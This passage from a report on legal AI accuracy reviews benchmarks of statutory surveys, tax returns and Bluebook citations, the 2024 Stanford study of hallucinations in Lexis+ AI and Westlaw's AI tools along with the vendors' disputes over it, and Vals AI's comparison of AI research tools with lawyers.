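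Researchers at Stanford built a much more capable search tool, the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA), to survey large legal codes. It splits a code into provisions and attaches the definitions, cross-referenced sections and parent provisions needed to understand each one. It can then discard provisions that lack certain keywords, to save computing time. Finally, a language model judges whether each remaining provision answers the question.

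Afane and colleagues, some of whom had helped build STARA, ran it on 1,647 LaborBench questions. They also tested the tools that Westlaw and LexisNexis sell for surveying the law of all 50 states. The table gives precision and recall for the "yes" answers.

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering yes every time | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Earlier search-based model | 66% | 57% | 81% |
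| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after corrections to the answer key | 92% | 94% | 89% |

The paper's abstract gives 70% for the earlier approach, and Hariri and Ho reported 71.6% for their most accurate combination of search method and model. STARA's lead over earlier systems is therefore between 11 and 17 points.

The two commercial products made opposite errors. Westlaw AI produced 596 apparent false positives, while Lexis+ AI missed most of the laws it was supposed to find. Lexis+ AI was also inconsistent. When the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all 50, 12 of its 24 answers changed, and its accuracy on them rose from 66% to 83%. Westlaw AI was at a disadvantage because its limit of 300 characters per query forced the researchers to leave out most of the context they gave the other systems.

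The table includes the last row because the government's lawyers also made mistakes. Of STARA's 181 apparent false positives, 135 were real provisions that the Labor Department's comparison had left out. For example, the comparison listed only financial hardship as a reason for California to waive repayment of excess benefits, but the statute also allows waivers for reasons of fairness or when the employer induced the overpayment.

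The corrected 92% isn't comparable with the commercial products' scores, because the researchers corrected the key only where STARA had disagreed with it. In a sample of three questions, 5 of Westlaw AI's 47 apparent false positives were correct, as were 3 of Lexis+ AI's 8. Corrections would probably raise both products' scores a little, and would also raise those of the 2024 models that Hariri and Ho graded against the same key. Nobody systematically rechecked the cases where STARA and the Labor Department agreed that a state had no such law, so the key may still be missing some laws.

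STARA's remaining errors included 69 missed provisions and 46 confirmed false positives. Of the misses, 24 came from two questions on which states word their laws very differently, so the keyword filter probably removed the relevant text. STARA also searched only statutes, so it couldn't find the rules on part-time job searches in Utah, Oregon and Nevada, which are in regulations or agency policy. Most of the false positives were reasoning errors, many involving expired rules. For instance, STARA said Michigan bases benefits on a worker's average after-tax weekly wage, which was true only for benefit years that began before October 2000. The question hadn't specified whether expired rules should count, so some of these errors are debatable.

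### Applying the rule to reach a number

Tax returns test whether a model can apply rules it has been told to use. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, July 2025) gave models 51 fairly simple federal returns for the 2024 tax year, with all the taxpayer's information and short instructions for each line of the main form. A return counted as correct only if every checked line was exactly right. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 32% of returns right without search, and 81% of individual lines.

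On one tax return, Gemini 2.5 Flash used the wrong federal poverty level to calculate a health insurance subsidy for a taxpayer with an income of $28,125. It used $15,060, the 2024 level for a single person, but the 2024 form requires the 2023 level of $14,580. The mistake put the taxpayer's income at 187% of the poverty level instead of 193%. Because the subsidy shrinks as that percentage rises, the taxpayer appeared to be entitled to more than the law allows. The mistake carried through the rest of the form, which also contained other errors.

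Models also tended to ignore an instruction about how to calculate the tax itself. For taxable income under $100,000, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) requires filers to look up the tax in a table. Claude Opus 4 instead applied the tax brackets to a head of household with $26,000 of taxable income:

$$0.10\times 16{,}550+0.12\times 9{,}450=2{,}789.$$

The table lists $2,792, apparently because it uses the tax on the midpoint, $26,025, for all incomes between $26,000 and $26,050. The model's arithmetic was right and the difference was trivial, but the return was still wrong under the rules. Allowing errors of up to $5 per line raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 32% to 52%.

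Han, Takashima and colleagues (*Law and Order*, 2026) repeated the test in autumn 2026 with newer models and returns for the 2025 tax year.

| Model | Returns exactly right, no search | With web search | Lines exactly right, no search | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 83.6% | 89.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 83.5% | 84.4% |
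| Kimi K3 | 6% | Not reported | 64.5% | Not reported |

Without search, the best models did only slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro had a year earlier. This probably understates their progress, because the 2025 returns needed newer figures, such as the cap on deductions for state and local taxes, which had just risen to $40,000 for most filers. Searching for such figures helped GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 a great deal, but they still got about a third of returns wrong.

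Errors cluster in tax returns too. Without search, GPT-6 gets 38% of returns entirely correct. If its errors were independent, it would get a 20-line return entirely correct only about 3% of the time. Each line feeds into the next, so one mistake can make many later lines wrong.

Agents that can use official guidance and fill in a workbook do better, although on different cases. *TaxLab*, a benchmark from Columbia University's DAPLab, has 55 returns for the 2025 tax year. It withholds some of the taxpayer's information, so the agent has to notice the gap and ask a simulated taxpayer. Claude Opus 5.5 got every key field right in 64.0% of cases, the best result among nine models. Claude Fable 5.1 reached the correct final outcome most often, in 81.8% of cases. Someone who checked only the refund or the balance due could therefore miss errors elsewhere in the return.

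DAPLab also found that access to IRS documents raised GPT-6 Astra's share of perfect returns by 7.3 percentage points. The strongest models' remaining errors were concentrated in a few areas. Claude Opus 5.5's error rate on the medical and dental expense deduction was 5.2 times its average. That deduction covers only spending above a percentage of income, so the model could have misapplied the threshold or misjudged which expenses count.

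### Are numbers a special weakness?

Most of these studies can't answer this question. Some LaborBench questions have whole-number answers, but Hariri and Ho scored only the yes/no ones. Tax returns consist almost entirely of numbers, so testing models on them provides no comparison with other kinds of legal question.

In September 2026, Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, compared 18 models on *Tax Agent Bench*, using 193 questions on US tax law, mainly corporate tax. The models could search the web, look up statutes and regulations by citation, and use a calculator. Tax professionals wrote a list of required points for each question, and a language model graded the answers. An answer scored zero if it missed an essential point and earned partial credit otherwise.

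In Vals AI's test, nearly every model did best on questions about numbers, which covered percentages, dollar thresholds, due dates and calculations. Claude Fable 5.1, the best model overall, scored 88% on these questions, compared with 79% on applying rules to a set of facts and 73% on filing requirements and forms. The number category has only 30 questions, so it may have been easy by chance. But the result is some evidence that current models aren't especially bad at legal numbers when they can look them up. Vals AI didn't score deadlines separately from the other numbers.

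GLM 5.3 scored 81% on locating the governing rules and sources, while GPT-5.5 scored 44%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest rate of fully correct answers, getting every required point right on 49% of the 193 questions. Many of the answers that failed left out required points. GPT-6 Astra wrote the shortest answers and had the lowest rate of fully correct ones, 21%.

Twelve of the 18 models scored zero on one public question about how New York and California treat a tax credit for business partners. Eleven of those 12 did not explain how New York treats a partner who gets credits from more than one business. That omission would not affect a reader who owned only one business, so a score of zero can overstate how misleading an answer is.

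Several features of legislation could explain models' errors, and the evidence is strongest for near-identical provisions. When Afane and colleagues asked which states let an agency deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits, Westlaw AI wrongly included 20 states. It had repeatedly confused this power with similar ones, such as deducting child support or recovering overpaid unemployment benefits. Gemini seems to have made the same kind of mistake when it chose the wrong year's poverty level.

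Hariri and Ho give another example. Federal law covers employers who had a worker on 20 days, each in a different week, and Colorado's law uses nearly the same words. Gemini correctly gave Colorado's threshold as 20 days but gave the federal one as 20 weeks, which made the two laws look different. The Labor Department's comparison calls the federal test the "20 weeks" rule, so Gemini may have taken the shorthand literally.

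Models also make mistakes with exceptions and conditions, although nobody has counted how often. In Utah, a state agency that overpays someone because of its own error can't recover its legal fees, but the person still has to repay the money. A hasty reader could mistake the provision for a waiver of the whole debt. The longer appeal deadline in Taranukhin and Shwartz's example is similarly easy to get wrong. Bock and colleagues found that models consistently made mistakes on parts of the tax code with complex eligibility rules, such as the Child Tax Credit.

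It's harder to tell how much definitions and cross-references matter. STARA attaches them to each provision and beat ordinary search by a wide margin. But it also examines far more provisions than the five that Hariri and Ho's systems retrieved, and the researchers didn't test the two differences separately. Frequent amendments make the law that models memorized out of date, but this may matter less when models can search. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 81% on questions about recent changes and comparisons across years, slightly higher than its score on applying rules to facts.

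Long calculations are another source of error. Han and colleagues counted how many earlier results each line of a tax form depends on. The longest chain had 30 steps, so small errors could add up. GPT-5.5's errors were concentrated in the longer chains, but this doesn't prove that small errors accumulated, because the lines at the end of long chains may also involve harder rules.

These findings come from a few areas of law, and none of the tests covers building limits, medicine doses, financial regulation or the EU's AI Act. Das and colleagues tested answers about the GDPR, but their error rates don't separate numbers from other kinds of claims. A good score on US tax thresholds is weak evidence that a model will state limits accurately in a field where the rules are less well documented or lack official worksheets.

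### Following a long rulebook exactly

The *Bluebook*, the standard manual for American legal citations, is a useful test of exact rule-following because it has more than 500 pages of rules, down to which commas to italicize, and they usually give one right answer. According to Demir and Canbaz, Dahl found in 2025 that models reached only 77% accuracy even when given the rules.

The 2026 revision of *Bye-bye, Bluebook* (Dahl and Martínez, 2025) reports lower scores for newer models, but it uses a new set of questions, so the drop from 77% doesn't show that models got worse. The researchers gave six models all the information needed for each citation and asked for the finished version. Without the *Bluebook*'s rules, the models averaged 42.6%, and Claude Opus 5 did best with 51.3%. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the relevant pages of the *Bluebook*, so that it didn't have to search for them, raised its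 accuracy from 42.2% to 63.1%.

The rules helped with some sources much more than others. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 45% to 73% on federal statutes, but only from 41% to 43% on regulations and other administrative sources. It stayed at 10.5% on statutes cited from an electronic database. These citations must include details such as the legislative session through which the database is current.

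Most of the errors wouldn't mislead anyone about the law. The researchers counted a citation as correct only if it matched exactly, including italics and small capitals. In one run with extra reasoning but without the rules supplied, ignoring the typeface raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on academic citations from 25% to 64.5%. A few errors were more serious. One model invented a volume and page number for an unpublished case, and another named the wrong publisher for a New York statute. The experiment with the rules supplied used the model's standard mode, and longer reasoning might have raised its score.

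Dahl and Martínez improved accuracy by having the model only sort the source information into labeled fields, such as party names and year, and having an ordinary program apply the formatting rules. Average accuracy for the six models rose from 42.6% to 75.0%, and the best result was 85.5%. Given correctly labeled fields, the program formatted 98.2% of a new set of citations correctly, so most of the remaining errors came from the model's sorting.

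The same division of work helps with taxes. Han and colleagues had GPT-6 turn the official forms and instructions into a program, which got 95% of 2025 returns exactly right on the first attempt and 100% after GPT-6 corrected it using sample returns. Other models' first attempts were much worse, but Claude Opus 5.5 improved from 52.5% to 95% by debugging its own program. GPT-6 got 66% using web search without a program, though this may not be exactly comparable. The scores without programs are all multiples of 2% and those with programs are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that the first group was tested on 50 returns and the second on 40.

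A program can also repeat a single mistake across many returns. One that GPT-5.5 wrote for the 2024 tax year got 91% of individual entries right but only 35% of whole returns, mainly because it miscalculated the refund line. A program with a perfect score can still contain errors, because the test returns exercised only about 73% of the possible branches in the calculations. Han and colleagues compared 50 randomly chosen entries in a program by Claude Opus 5.5 with a human-written reference program and found that seven could give different results for the same input. Six were the model's mistakes. The seventh was an error in the reference program, which used $400,000 for certain widowed taxpayers instead of the $200,000 given in the instructions.

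## Do legal research products that search a database make fewer errors?

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated American legal research. In late 2023 both companies began selling AI tools that search their databases before answering, and advertised this search as a remedy for hallucination. Wellen promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" in *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations*, a post on the LexisNexis website. Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, said searching first reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero", according to LawNext, a legal technology news site.

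Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested these claims between March and May 2024 and published the final results in April 2025. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of their questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a database search. Both vendors have since released successors to the versions tested, so we can infer little from these results about how often the newer products make errors.

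### How the test worked

The researchers preregistered their 202 questions, filing them with a public registry before the test so that they couldn't pick questions after seeing which ones the products got wrong. They had tried only one of the questions on a product beforehand. They later reworded a few questions for clarity, but leaving those out changes each product's hallucination rate by no more than two percentage points. Two of the study's best-known examples, Lexis+ AI's answer about abortion law and Practical Law's answer about Justice Ginsburg, came from earlier trial runs and don't count toward the results.

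Eighty of the questions were general legal research, such as bar exam problems and requests to explain a doctrine. Another 70 had answers that depended on the place or the date, such as whether disability law in the Sixth Circuit requires employers to accommodate an employee who has trouble commuting. Twenty-two contained a false premise. One of these was a request for a case holding that a pedestrian who absorbs sunlight meant for someone's solar panels is guilty of theft. The last 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

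The researchers pasted each question into a new conversation in Lexis+ AI, AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, a more limited Thomson Reuters product. For comparison, they gave the same questions to GPT-4 without search and told it to cite cases and not to hedge unless it had to.

One of three graders scored each answer by hand, using the scheme described earlier, in which an answer is hallucinated if it contains anything false or cites a source that doesn't support it. A fourth grader, working only from the written instructions, then scored a sample of 48 answers and agreed with the original grade on 41 of them (85.4%).

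Two graders will sometimes agree by luck, especially when there are only three labels to choose from. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected if each grader assigned their usual mix of labels at random. A kappa of 0 means the graders agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agreed. The study's kappa was 0.77, which is good for a task this open-ended. It implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 37% of answers. But the graders disagreed on seven of the 48 answers, so a gap of two or three points between products wouldn't mean much.

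### The results

The last column of this table leaves out incomplete answers, meaning refusals and correct answers without a citation. It is calculated from the study's counts.

| System (tested March to May 2024) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
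| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4, no search | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on 34 questions (fourth column), but Lexis+ AI gave 131 accurate answers and Practical Law gave only 40. A product that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, and Practical Law declined many. It searches how-to guides and articles, not cases and statutes, so it often found nothing it could use to answer.

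Declining to answer is much better than making something up, since a lawyer who gets no answer will look elsewhere. But the last column is more useful to a lawyer who does get an answer and wants to know how far to trust it. By this measure, the two Thomson Reuters products were barely more reliable than GPT-4. They hallucinated on fewer questions mostly because they gave fewer complete answers. GPT-4 gave 98 accurate answers and Westlaw's tool gave 85, although a gap that small could be due to chance.

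Lexis+ AI did clearly better than the others. With 202 questions, chance could easily shift its 17% error rate by five points in either direction and Westlaw's 33% by six or seven, but Lexis+ AI's rate would still be lower.

The benefit of search also depended on the type of question. The next table counts hallucinated answers.

| Type of question | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
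| General research (80 questions) | 16 | 27 | 11 | 34 |
| Specific to a place or date (70) | 13 | 29 | 18 | 34 |
| False premise (22) | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Factual recall (30) | 1 | 5 | 4 | 17 |

Search made the biggest difference on factual recall, but mainly by stopping the products from guessing. When the researchers asked who wrote ten obscure opinions, GPT-4 got nine wrong. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw got none wrong, but gave incomplete answers for seven and nine of the ten, respectively, even though both are connected to the opinions themselves.

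Search may have increased errors on some questions. Twenty of the general questions were about well-established rules, such as the four factors that decide whether copying is fair use. GPT-4 hallucinated on one of the twenty, Lexis+ AI on none, and Westlaw's tool on nine. The fair use factors appear many times in a model's training data, so it can usually recite them without search. Giving it cases to summarize creates new chances for error.

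GPT-4 also handled false premises well. Two questions were about the career of a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. GPT-4 did not accept the false premise in either, while Lexis+ AI hallucinated on both. In one answer, Lexis+ AI credited Wilgarten with a real Virginia decision that a different judge had written.

These results don't isolate the effect of search. Westlaw's tool appeared to run on GPT-4, but the researchers couldn't see which version it used, what instructions Thomson Reuters had given it or exactly which passages it received. Measuring the effect of search would require giving one model the same questions with and without the database, and only the vendors could have done that.

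### Longer answers, more errors

Westlaw's tool gave the longest answers, averaging 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Practical Law. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the length of Westlaw's answers is one reason for its high hallucination rate, since their scoring penalizes long answers.

A rough calculation suggests how much length could explain. Lexis+ AI hallucinated in 21% of its complete answers. If every word carried the same independent risk, answers of 350 words at Lexis+ AI's error rate would contain a hallucination

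$$1-(1-0.21)^{350/219}\approx 31\%$$

of the time. Westlaw's actual rate was 44%, so length would account for a little under half of the gap. Practical Law is a further reason to doubt that length was the main problem, since it wrote the shortest answers and had the highest rate of the three products by this measure.

The researchers also compared the hallucinated answers with the documents each product had retrieved. They attributed 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations at least partly to faulty reasoning, so the model often misinterpreted useful material that the search had found. The most common cause of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations was a search that missed the best sources, which contributed to 47% of them.

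### What the errors looked like

Some answers reversed what a court had decided. Westlaw's tool wrote that when a lender receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan, part of the money counts as returned, citing the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* (2014), which held the opposite. Four of the ten Westlaw errors that the study describes in detail were reversals like this one.

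Others confused a party's argument with the court's ruling. Westlaw's tool reported that *United States v. Winter Rose Old Rock* had found a federal statute on supervised release unconstitutional. The defendant had argued this, but the Tenth Circuit rejected it. Judges normally summarize each side's position before ruling on it, so a real opinion can clearly state a rule that the court refused to adopt.

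The products also got the hierarchy of courts wrong. According to Westlaw's tool, the Nebraska Supreme Court reversed a US Supreme Court decision on a question of federal law. No state court has that power, and the Nebraska opinion didn't mention the decision.

Lexis+ AI presented an overruled case as good law when it described when the police may search a car for a driver's identification. It relied on a California decision called *Arturo D.* and cited *People v. Lopez* in support, but *Lopez* is the decision that overturned *Arturo D.*

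Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Westlaw's citation checker, KeyCite, uses a red flag to warn lawyers that a case is no longer good law on at least one point. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool wrote its answer first, then added citations and suppressed any with a red flag. If they are right, the tool was removing the sources of the statements most likely to be false.

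None of the 20 errors the study describes in detail involves an invented case, although in one, Westlaw's tool invented a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. The researchers chose these examples and don't report how many answers in the full set cited a nonexistent source. They also mention a 2024 social media post in which a user reported that Lexis+ AI had cited cases from 2025. Even so, the products' typical error seems to have been misreading real law. A lawyer who only checked that each citation existed would have missed most of the 20 errors.

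### The dispute of May 2024

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, didn't include AI-Assisted Research. It compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI, and reported that they answered 65% and 18% of questions accurately, respectively. LawNext called this an apples-to-oranges comparison, because only the LexisNexis product searched cases and statutes. Thomson Reuters objected that Practical Law wasn't meant for this kind of legal research. Greg Lambert, who manages knowledge services at a law firm, asked Westlaw's tool the question about Justice Ginsburg's supposed dissent, and it correctly answered that she hadn't dissented.

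The researchers replied that they had asked for access to Westlaw's tool three times and Thomson Reuters had refused each time. The company then agreed to provide it. The researchers ran all the questions between May 23 and 27, and on May 30 Stanford HAI added the results to its public summary, *AI on Trial*.

The complaint that the first test used the wrong product was fair, but the retest didn't help Thomson Reuters much. Westlaw's tool gave about twice as many accurate answers as Practical Law's, but also about twice as many hallucinated ones.

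LexisNexis disputed the hallucination rate reported in the study, but its *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* promoted the study's lopsided comparison with Practical Law.

### The vendors' own figures

In June 2024, Dahn responded that AI-Assisted Research was about 90% accurate in Thomson Reuters' internal tests, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). The company wrote on its website that it had used hundreds of realistic questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the Stanford team had found more errors partly because it asked types of question that customers rarely or never ask.

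A rough check using the study's counts suggests that unrealistic questions did not cause the low score of Westlaw's tool. The least realistic questions are presumably the 52 that contain a false premise or ask for a simple fact. Without them, the tool's hallucination rate rises from 33% to 37%, and its accuracy reaches only 45%.

The other 150 questions may be harder than the ones lawyers typically research. Thirty came from Supreme Court cases, and the Court often takes up questions that have divided the lower courts. Another 19 were about current disagreements between circuits. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and say that their rates don't estimate how often the products fail in ordinary use. If customers mostly ask about settled law, the product could have done much better for them. But the product hallucinated nine times on 20 questions about well-established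 rules, which is hard to reconcile with 90% accuracy.

The Stanford team and Thomson Reuters may also have counted different things as errors. *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (Dahn, 2024) distinguishes answers that are entirely wrong from otherwise correct answers that contain either a wrong reference or a wrong statement. The Stanford team counted all three kinds of error as hallucinations. Thomson Reuters didn't specify how its graders treated wrong references or statements in otherwise correct answers. If they passed answers whose main conclusion was right, both figures could be roughly accurate. Outsiders can't check this because the company didn't publish its questions or grades.

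Dahn prefers "errors" to "hallucinations" because many people take "hallucinations" to mean only invented material, and customers care just as much about real cases that don't fit the question. The researchers hold a similar view, but they disagree with Dahn about how much harm the errors do. Dahn considers a wrong reference low-risk because a lawyer will notice it on reading the case, and compares AI answers to treatises, which can also be out of date. Dahn thinks lawyers would have to check every answer even if the error rate fell to 1%, but that the tool would still save them hours by pointing to the right material. The researchers worry that checking every statement would use up the time saved. Neither side measured how long the checking takes. Customers told Thomson Reuters that the tool saved them hours, though they may not have been checking every statement.

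LexisNexis gave no accuracy figure. Its chief product officer, Jeff Pfeifer, said in a statement printed in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) that the company's own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate. He also pointed out that LexisNexis had upgraded the product in late April, after the test. The upgrade is a good reason not to apply the 17% figure to later versions, but it doesn't make the figure wrong for the version customers were using in March and April.

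Pfeifer defended the "hallucination-free" slogan by stressing the word "linked". Users could open the source of a linked citation, he said, and LexisNexis couldn't validate a citation that had no link. Wellen had acknowledged in the LexisNexis post that the promise was "not perfection". The company later reworded that post, and *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Trustworthy Linked Legal Citations* (Wellen, 2024) now calls the links "verified and reliable" instead of hallucination-free. By August 2025, LexisNexis (2025) was telling users to trust only linked citations and to verify each one before using it.

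The objections limit how far the results generalize, but they don't justify the marketing claims. The researchers were testing whether search had solved hallucination, and a varied set of hard questions was enough to test that. Dahn's "nearly zero" is easier to defend than the other claims if it referred only to invented authorities. In the original interview, which LawNext quotes at length, Dahn went on to talk about made-up case names and statutes. A lawyer who heard only the short version would probably have thought it covered other errors too.

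### The products since 2024

LawNext's *In AI Smackdown, Law Librarians Compare Legal AI Research Platforms* (2025) describes a February 2025 comparison of newer versions of these products. Three law librarians asked Lexis+ AI, Westlaw Precision AI and vLex's Vincent AI three questions about California and Ninth Circuit law.

All three products gave the correct deadline, ten days, for seeking a certain kind of early appeal. The second question was whether employees can sue under a California law that had taken effect a year earlier and covers leave after a reproductive loss. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw found no explicit right to sue. Vincent AI found one, partly on the basis of a regulation that the others had missed. The librarian who ran the test, Mark Gediman, didn't say which answer was right.

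The third question asked for the standard for appealing a decision on whether a case can proceed as a class action. All three products named the correct standard. But Lexis+ AI left out California's "death knell" doctrine, which requires a party who is refused a class action to appeal immediately. A lawyer who relied on its answer could have lost the right to appeal, yet the answer could still have counted as accurate under the Stanford scoring rules. Westlaw's answer mentioned the requirement, but in a list where a reader might have overlooked it. Many of the secondary sources it cited were also irrelevant.

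These results are encouraging, but three questions are too few to establish an error rate. A product that hallucinates on a third of questions would have about a 30% chance of answering three without hallucinating.

There is little other evidence. The statutory surveys that Afane and colleagues ran on both vendors' products tested a different feature. LLRX lists a 2025 academic comparison that included Lexis+ AI, but it took place in 2024, and the October 2025 comparison by Vals AI covered neither vendor. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study based on interviews with public defenders, one lawyer complained that the Westlaw and Lexis tools often cite cases that don't support the stated rule, giving as an example an answer about whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity as a defense. This matches the pattern from 2024, but it is one person's impression, and the lawyer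 may have been using an old version.

The vendors' main products have also changed. According to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025 and Thomson Reuters released a new CoCounsel in August 2025. *LLM Agents in Law* (2026), a survey of the field, classifies both as agents. Both could be far more reliable than the 2024 tools, since the underlying models have improved a great deal, but no independent team appears to have published an error rate for either on open-ended legal questions.

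Part of the reason is limited access. When Magesh and colleagues did their Stanford study, LexisNexis's terms of service prohibited automated queries, so the researchers had to paste in every question by hand. They also had to read the cited cases to grade the answers. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of research on legal AI, notes that such studies appear slowly while the products change quickly. The final version of the Stanford study came out about a year after the tests, when LexisNexis was already selling Protégé.

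In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, the Sixth Circuit criticized a lawyer over briefs prepared with Westlaw's new CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. According to LLRX, the briefs cited real cases but contained false quotations and misleading legal arguments. The lawyer had relied on staff to check the output. Errors of the kind found in 2024 were therefore still reaching courts, though one lawyer's briefs can't show how often CoCounsel makes them.

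## How do AI tools compare with lawyers on the same questions?

A hallucination rate of 17% or 33% is hard to interpret without knowing how often lawyers would get the same questions wrong. The Stanford team that measured those rates in 2024 did not test lawyers. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compares lawyers with AI products, though different products from those in the Stanford study. On 200 questions about US law, the AI products scored about 80% for accuracy and the lawyers 71%.

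### The Vals AI test

Law firms including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss supplied the questions, along with reference answers and sources. Vals AI gave the questions to three legal research products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, and to ChatGPT, which searches the web by default. It collected the products' answers in the first three weeks of July 2025. A US law firm provided lawyers experienced in research, who had two weeks to answer the same questions and could use any tool except generative AI. They took about 23 minutes per question, according to LawSites, a legal technology blog.

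Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. At least two people graded each answer, and a third checked any score of zero. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, authoritativeness (the quality of the cited sources) 40%, and appropriateness (whether the answer was clear enough to send to a client) 10%.

The legal products scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. Overall, the four AI products scored between 74% and 78%, with the legal products slightly ahead of ChatGPT. The lawyers scored 69% overall.

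The legal products were ahead because of their sources, which averaged 76% for authoritativeness, compared with 70% for ChatGPT's. ChatGPT had better sources only on questions that required the newest material, probably because it searched the open web, while legal products often search only their own databases. On accuracy, ChatGPT beat the legal products' average on five of the ten question types and tied on another. The legal databases therefore seem to have improved the citations more than the answers.

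The lawyers beat the AI products on four of the ten question types. One question was whether California law lets a buyer cancel a deal or claim triple damages if a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed broker. The lawyers recognized "sponsor" as a finance term, realized that the question was about securities, and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, in some cases because they answered as if it were about real estate. On another question, whether the Federal Trade Commission has power over nonprofits, the lawyers cited the statute and one ruling but didn't explain the exceptions. They scored 18%, while every AI product scored at least 80%.

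Fourteen questions required the law of more than one jurisdiction. Scores on these averaged 14 points lower than on the other questions, and only ChatGPT did as well on them as on the rest. One was how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application for financial assistance. The reference answer was three as of March 2025, but one of the three, Colorado, had repealed its law effective July 1, just before the products answered. ChatGPT found the two laws still in force, though it cited only an article. The legal products found only one of them or neither. With only fourteen questions, ChatGPT's advantage on them could easily be luck.

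Vals AI also reports that the AI products outscored the lawyers on 150 questions. It gives the average margin as 31 points where the AI products won and 9 points where the lawyers won. Those margins don't fit the overall scores. If the lawyers won the remaining quarter of the questions, the AI products' average lead would be

$$0.75\times 31-0.25\times 9=21$$

points, when their actual lead was between 5 and 9. The margins must describe some narrower comparison, so they are best ignored.

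### Why 80% accuracy doesn't mean a 20% hallucination rate

Graders gave each answer up to three points for accuracy. An answer got three if it was correct with at most minor omissions, and two if it reached the right conclusion but had small errors or left something out. It got one if it was right in substance but too flawed to rely on, and zero if it was wrong or missing.

A score of 80% is an average of 2.4 points. A product could reach it with threes on 80% of the questions and zeros on the other 20%, for wrong or missing answers, or with threes on 40% and twos on the other 60%, for answers that are flawed but not substantively wrong.

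Neither percentage would be a hallucination rate. The products' hallucination rates could have been lower than 20%, because an answer can lose accuracy points just for leaving something out, which isn't a hallucination. They could also have been higher, because a correct answer that cites an irrelevant case loses points for authoritativeness, not accuracy, and Magesh and colleagues would count it as hallucinated.

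The lawyers' average of 71% was lower than the AI products' because the lawyers more often got partial credit, but they also got fewer zeros. Someone who mainly wanted to avoid a completely wrong answer might have done better with the lawyers. However, some of the AI products' zeros couldn't have misled anyone, because technical faults left Counsel Stack with no answer to four questions and Midpage with none to three.

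### Was it a fair test?

Some features of the test worked against the lawyers. Vals AI believes they lost points for short answers that left out parts of the reference answer, although a busy client might have preferred those answers. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* adds that the lawyers apparently had no strong incentive to keep researching and no supervising partner to send back weak work.

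Each question also told the products where to look, for example in federal case law, so they rarely had to work out which jurisdiction's law applied. Most of the questions seem to have been direct, with a single answer, as Mondaq's *Human vs Machine vs Legal Machine* points out. None involved preparing material for a court filing. Tara Waters, a consultant who works with Vals AI, told Artificial Lawyer that public chatbots have caused the big problems in court filings.

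However, the researchers asked each question without follow-up and didn't use the products' specialized workflows. A tool designed for 50-state surveys, for example, would probably have done better on that task.

The benchmark's biggest gap is that the market leaders are missing. LawSites reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in. Vendors could also withdraw before publication, and vLex withdrew Vincent AI, saying the benchmark wasn't designed for enterprise tools. Vals AI discloses a customer relationship with at least one participant, though blind grading by outsiders limits how much that relationship could have affected the scores.

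The study is good evidence that by mid-2025, AI tools with search could match lawyers on short, self-contained research questions. It is weaker evidence that the tools were better, because their nine-point lead is small enough that the lawyers' brief answers and lack of incentive could explain much of it.

A newer evaluation covers current models but doesn't seem to include lawyers. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) reports that Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures tested 23 models on 252 civil legal problems from six states. The models could search the web and question a simulated client, and an automated evaluator scored them against criteria written by experts. Qwen 3.8 Max met 76% of the criteria and Claude Sonnet 5.5 met 75%, a difference within the margin of error. Models met 78% to 87% of the criteria for explaining legal concepts,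 but only 30% to 50% of those for identifying a specific local service, such as a legal aid office. None of the 23 reached 80%, which Vals AI set as the standard for a dependable first contact. Without a human baseline, we can't tell whether the staff of a legal aid hotline would reach it.

### Law professors against chatbots

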